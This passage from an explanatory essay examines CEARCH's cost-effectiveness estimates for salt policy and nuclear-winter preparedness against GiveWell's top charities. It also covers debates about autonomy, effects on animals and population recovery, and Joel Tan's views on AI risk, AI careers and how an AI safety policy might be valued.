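GiveWell is stricter than CEARCH about individual numbers and makes more adjustments. After an internal comparison, Tan concluded that CEARCH's multiples may be up to three times too high. A cause that just clears CEARCH's bar of ten times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness should therefore still be about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell. In May 2025, he estimated that CEARCH's grants were nominally 30 to 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell, or 9 to 15 times by his more conservative guess.

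In July 2025 GiveWell published a preliminary estimate that salt reduction in China and India averts a death for about $855. Tan says this is about five times as cost-effective as GiveWell's existing top charities. That is half of what his threefold correction would suggest. Even five times may be too high if he is comparing costs per death, since hypertension mostly kills older adults, who lose fewer years of life than the young children whom mosquito nets save. But GiveWell reached a favourable result using its own stricter methods, which is good evidence that salt policy is at least competitive.

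Dividing CEARCH's estimate for winter policy by three would still leave it at about ten times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness. That correction accounts for GiveWell's stricter methods, but not for possible errors about whether trade would stop or how much a government plan would help. It may also be too small for some health policies. Charity Entrepreneurship's average cost per DALY for soda taxes was 64 times CEARCH's figure.

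### The freedom to eat salt

In the shallow report on salt policy, Tan left out the harm of restricting people's choices because he expected it to be negligible. For the deep report, CEARCH surveyed people on how much they would mind being unable to eat salty food, and reduced its estimate of the policy's benefit by 8%.

CEARCH discounted the respondents' concern for autonomy because they were effective altruists, and highly educated people tend to be more libertarian. Kristof, an EA Forum writer, objected that this treats a strong concern for autonomy as a reason to give it less weight. Tan replied that CEARCH wants to know how much the average person values free choice, so it has to correct for an unusual sample. He cited political research that consistently finds more libertarian values among educated people. He also saw no reason to prioritize autonomy over life and health, and argued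 that people in poorer countries generally care more about their families' health and escaping poverty than about abstract freedom.

Correcting an unrepresentative sample is reasonable, but surveying people in the countries concerned would be much better than adjusting for education. The dispute hardly affects the ranking. If the harm were 40% of the benefit instead of 8%, salt policy would still avert about 15,000 DALYs per $100,000, or nearly 20 times GiveWell. Tan also argues that shoppers don't notice when manufacturers reduce salt gradually. Limits on salt in manufactured food provide more than half of the expected cut in sodium, and CEARCH's salt grants have gone to this policy. People who think governments shouldn't change diets, however large the benefit, will still object.

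### Effects on animals

Grilo argues that donors who value animal and human welfare equally shouldn't fund winter policy at all. He calculated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens are about 60 times as cost-effective using Pinsent's estimate for winter policy, and 500 times using his own corrections to it. Pinsent replied that this conclusion is almost inevitable for anyone who rejects a preference for humans and accepts the moral weights published by the research group Rethink Priorities. He wrote that CEARCH isn't opposed in principle to assessing animal causes, but he doubted that pressing the case for chickens would win over many more donors.

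Saving people also affects animals, most obviously because people eat them. Tan says CEARCH has tried to measure this harm, allowing for wild animals and for its own bias in favour of humans. It concluded that saving lives is still good on balance, but less good than if the effects on animals were ignored.

Grilo thinks the effect on wild animals may matter more. He suspects that many of them have lives not worth living, so feeding more people could reduce suffering by turning wild land into cropland. Tan pointed out that a nuclear winter would kill vast numbers of wild animals, so on this view preparing for one may be self-defeating. Grilo answered that extra cropland would reduce their numbers further. Effects on animals could therefore change how salt policy and nuclear winter policy compare with each other and with GiveWell.

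Tan is reluctant to publish his human–animal comparisons partly because he expects that inviting comments would draw him into long debates about fundamental questions, which would take time away from CEARCH's research and its work with donors. In 2025 he planned to wait for new research and perhaps review the subject in early 2026. His reasons are understandable, but outsiders can't check his conclusion about saving lives without seeing the numbers.

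### Would the population recover?

CEARCH's DALY estimates leave out people who would be born later. If future generations count, the value of preventing a catastrophe depends partly on whether the population would recover. If it recovered, most of the long-term future would remain intact even after a disaster that killed most of humanity, but otherwise every later generation would be smaller. Hypertension mostly kills people who have already had their children, whereas famine also kills the young and could cause whole societies to collapse. Saving a life from catastrophe might then be worth more than saving one from disease.

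Pinsent argues that a full recovery is unlikely. Attitudes to family size change slowly, so people who had planned on one or two children wouldn't suddenly want five. If a billion people survived, returning to eight billion at the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500 would take about 2,000 years. Rapid rebuilding would be safer, but it would also bring back the conditions in which people have small families, so the population would peak lower than it otherwise would. It might then shrink, leaving fewer people and less time to find a remedy. Pinsent also worries that societies could keep birth rates high through authoritarian rule or by restricting women's roles. He concludes that avoiding catastrophes that come close to ending humanity should rank alongside avoiding extinction.

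Tan agrees there are strong reasons to doubt a recovery, but he says this makes reducing existential risk less valuable. The two conclusions are compatible because, if a small group of survivors would never rebuild a large population, saving that group from extinction achieves less and preventing the original catastrophe achieves more.

This probably adds little to the case for Pinsent's campaign, because most of the harm in his model comes from milder cooling, which would leave the great majority of people alive. It matters more for severe nuclear winters, for which there is the least evidence. Pinsent looked at the Black Death and China's Great Leap Forward famine, but both struck societies where small families weren't yet the norm.

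### Where the money went

CEARCH's grants up to May 2025 funded health policy work on salt and soda taxes. Tan said then that CEARCH had moved only about $100,000 a year in this area, and ten times as much when it helped a partner raise money for mental health. He thinks many donors are uncomfortable with policy work because any single campaign is likely to fail.

Other organisations have since done more on salt reduction. Fairless (2024), a report that credits Tan's extensive advice, made the case for a new salt charity, and Charity Entrepreneurship looked for founders to start it that year. By September 2025, GiveWell had granted Resolve to Save Lives $700,000 for salt reduction in China, a grant Tan described as exploratory. CEARCH had earlier recommended the same charity's salt work in South and Southeast Asia.

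By May 2025, no donor had taken up the nuclear-winter recommendation. Pinsent had named two organisations that could do the work, ALLFED and Global Shield, which promotes policy on catastrophic risks in the US. ALLFED thought he undervalued research, which it sees as the foundation for any advocacy. Pinsent agreed that advocacy needs research but still recommended that donors put additional money into advocacy first.

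## What has Tan estimated and said about AI risk and AI policy?

CEARCH's public results cover 22 causes, including nuclear war and tinnitus, but not AI. The EA Forum's page on CEARCH lists no reports on AI either. CEARCH therefore has no known estimate for AI regulation, advocacy or safety research to compare with its estimates for salt policy or nuclear winter. Tan may have private estimates, since he keeps his comparisons of humans and animals unpublished, and CEARCH withholds its model of persuading doctors to donate because it uses confidential information.

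What Tan has said publicly about AI comes mostly from a modelling choice in one report and a long argument about AI careers.

### Why the nuclear model left out AI

For the extinction discount in its report on nuclear arms limits, CEARCH counted only the risk of nuclear war. Tan left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because he thought their chances were marginal. He left out AI because, he wrote, there were precise forecasts for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) but less precise ones for how much existential risk it would bring.

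AI risk is hard to estimate, but leaving it out of a discount rate has the same effect as setting it to zero. Tan included other very uncertain numbers in the same model, such as a 0.1% chance that Russia would accept the limit. His general uncertainty discount might cover a little AI risk, though he meant it for causes nobody can yet identify.

A simplified calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Tan's four discounts total 2.56% a year, so a constant yearly benefit is worth about 39 years of its present value. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year (an invented figure, not Tan's):

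1 ÷ 0.0356 ≈ 28 years

The benefit falls by 28%, which is small next to the doubts about whether anyone could win such a treaty.

With an extra 1% a year, a benefit loses 1% of its value if it arrives next year, 39% if it arrives in 50 years, and 63% if it arrives in a century. Health charities would also lose some value, because a child saved from malaria today takes decades to live the years that count as DALYs. Sixty expected years would shrink to about 45. The treaty would lose more, because someone it saves in 2075 has to survive until then and then live the remaining years. Allowing for both effects, the treaty's multiple of GiveWell would fall by roughly a sixth.

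A constant rate may also be a poor way to model AI risk. If the danger were concentrated in one period with a 20% chance of extinction, all benefits after that period would lose 20% of their value, no matter how much later they came. AI could also shorten benefits without killing anyone. For example, if it helped researchers cure high blood pressure, a salt law would prevent fewer deaths.

A higher risk of extinction from AI makes other work less valuable, but it also makes reducing that risk more valuable. With eight billion people alive, a 1% yearly chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths a year. Tan's nuclear model implies about 21 million (3.22 billion deaths at 0.64% a year). An AI extinction risk of 0.26% a year would match that. If AI risk was high enough to justify a significant discount on other work, it would therefore also have been a strong reason to research AI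 as a cause, although the size of a risk doesn't show that donors can reduce it.

### The argument over AI careers

Tan's fullest discussion of AI comes from *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (Tan, 2024), a study of funding for "meta" work. Such work tries to help the EA movement do more good by finding causes, raising donations or steering people into useful jobs. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, commissioned the study to learn which kinds of meta work had too much money and which had too little.

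CEARCH counted $419 million of meta funding from 2021 to 2023, of which Open Philanthropy gave $299 million. About $274 million, or 65% of the total, went to longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-term future and includes AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Global health received $67 million. CEARCH didn't say whether longtermism deserved its share. It thought the answer depended on whether to count people who would exist only because of one's actions, and on how far to trust theoretical reasoning over empirical evidence.

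A donor who posts as AGB, whom CEARCH had interviewed, was one of the largest supporters of the careers charity 80,000 Hours from 2014 to 2018. He had since come to doubt that extra money for it did any good on balance, and Tan wrote that AGB's views were "reasonably close to my own".

AGB thought 80,000 Hours ranked AI so highly that it drew people away from good work elsewhere. He illustrated this with two made-up characters. Alice is persuaded that her career matters far more than her donations, but she can't get any of the recommended jobs and ends up not donating either. Bob leaves valuable work for a well-paid job in AI, but can't really explain how it improves anything. AGB also mentioned a worry he didn't share, that 80,000 Hours may have led many people into making AI more capable, and said this might make even some donors who put AI risk first refuse to fund the organization.

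Tan's own objection was to how 80,000 Hours measures its impact. The charity estimates how many careers it has changed and weights each change by how much good it expects the new work to do. Tan accepted this in principle but thought the weights were probably the biggest source of uncertainty, since causes can differ in value by many orders of magnitude. Much of the work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming, or who fears that sending more people into AI adds to the danger, could reasonably put the charity's impact at zero or well below it.

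Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80,000 Hours changes 100 careers, 75 of them into AI, and that each of the other 25 does one unit of good. The total is 775 units if each AI career does ten units of good, 25 if each does none, and minus 50 if each does one unit of harm. Better data on who changed jobs wouldn't help a donor determine which total is right.

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that the estimates were very rough and that the charity didn't put much weight on them. It also used other evidence, including a survey of 2,138 users, of whom 1,021 said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 said that it had reduced it. The survey doesn't do much to answer Tan, because people who moved into AI after 80,000 Hours convinced them it was the most important problem will naturally think that the move increased their impact.

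In the discussion under CEARCH's report, Koehler also wrote that it was "totally reasonable" to disagree with 80,000 Hours about AI, and personally worried that its advice on working at AI companies might be wrong. Another commenter cited the 2022 EA Survey, in which 28.6% of the people who had found EA through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest rating, almost the same share as among all respondents. So 80,000 Hours doesn't attract only people who care about AI, but the survey question didn't cover what work they went on to do.

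### How openly should a charity state its focus?

Tan also thought that many users didn't realise how much 80,000 Hours favoured AI. He guessed that at least 75% of its additional resources went to AGI and other catastrophic risks. Its front page didn't mention this focus, and he had to read 22 paragraphs of the "Start Here" page to find that it put existential risk first. Tan had been an EA donor for years, but he didn't understand how focused on AGI 80,000 Hours was until he joined Charity Entrepreneurship's programme. He suggested that it state its priorities up front, as CEARCH does by telling grant applicants that it is looking for work on chronic disease policy.

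Koehler answered that 80,000 Hours was open to any cause but had a view about which was most pressing, and published its ranking on one of its most popular pages. Another commenter pointed out that AI was clearly first in that ranking. But the ranking doesn't show how the charity divides its staff and money.

80,000 Hours soon became much more explicit about its focus on AGI. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the charity would focus its new efforts on helping people make the arrival of AGI safe, while keeping its older material online. The charity thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. Jess Binksmith, its chief of staff, hoped that the explicit focus would also make the charity's views clearer on its website.

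That largely addresses Tan's complaint about openness, but his complaint about measurement now matters more because a larger share of the charity's value depends on how much good an AI career does.

In 2025 Tan also said that nuclear risk was more neglected than AI within EA. That year ALLFED launched an emergency appeal for $800,000, warning that it would otherwise have to halve its budget. But nuclear work is not the better choice unless additional money can also be spent usefully, and by then CEARCH had dropped its research on arms limits.

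### What would an estimate of AI policy need?

Others have tried to put existential risk and health on one scale. In 2023, Rethink Priorities released an early version of its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool for evaluating work in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It considered this version inadequate for definitive comparisons. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post noted that the results for existential risk depended mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it expands.

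Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* adds that low confidence in any one scenario leaves little confidence in any one estimate of the value of reducing existential risk. Rethink Priorities also measured how uncertainty grows with time, which gives a reason to put less weight on long-range estimates. Tan's uncertainty discount similarly reduces their weight, but he chose a flat rate of 0.1% a year rather than deriving one from data.

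Tan's person-affecting view avoids most of the problem about the size of the future, because it leaves out people who would exist only if humanity survived. An estimate for AI policy could then use his usual formula. Imagine a $10 million campaign for a safety law. Suppose (again, the numbers are invented) that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the law would remove a hundredth of that risk, and the campaign has a 3.5% chance of getting it passed. With 7.8 billion people and Tan's 29.3 DALYs per death, the result is

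1% × 1% × 3.5% × 7.8 billion × 29.3 ÷ 100 ≈ 8,000 DALYs per $100,000

The campaign would just reach CEARCH's bar of ten times GiveWell, without counting future generations. If the chance of extinction were 10%, the campaign would be about 100 times as cost-effective as GiveWell. If the risk stayed at 1% but the law removed only a ten-thousandth of it, the campaign would be a tenth as cost-effective as GiveWell. If the law made AI slightly more dangerous, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies, the campaign would do harm.

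An 80,000 Hours newsletter quoted under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* used similar reasoning. It estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even without counting future generations. To clear CEARCH's tenfold bar, the same reduction would have to cost less than about $23 billion.

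Governments can justify paying much more than donors can to reduce AI risk. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk from AI would warrant action on a large economic scale. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is a good argument for public spending, but a donor who could save a life through GiveWell for a few thousand dollars needs AI work to be far more cost-effective than this.

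The hardest input to estimate is probably how much of the risk a law would remove. Past lobbying offers some guide to a campaign's cost and chance of success, and forecasters can at least give estimates of the risk. For salt, Tan had meta-analyses linking sodium to blood pressure, but no comparable evidence links an AI law to the chance of extinction. The estimate would also have to account for laws that governments would have passed anyway and for useful AI that the law delayed.

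In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of this kind and mostly got explanations of why there were so few. Michael Dickens replied that the inputs would be largely made up, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results, but he still thought people should attempt more such estimates. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, pointed out that the field changes quickly. A group that works with one political party might become much less effective after an election. CEARCH took just over eight months to get from its first report on hypertension to its deep one, so an AI estimate could be out of date before it had gone through all three rounds.

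Narrower estimates may be more practical. By April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch and a colleague at Manifund had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda suggested stating a set of assumptions, then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Donors who disagree about the probability of extinction or the value of future people could then look for the estimate that matches their beliefs.
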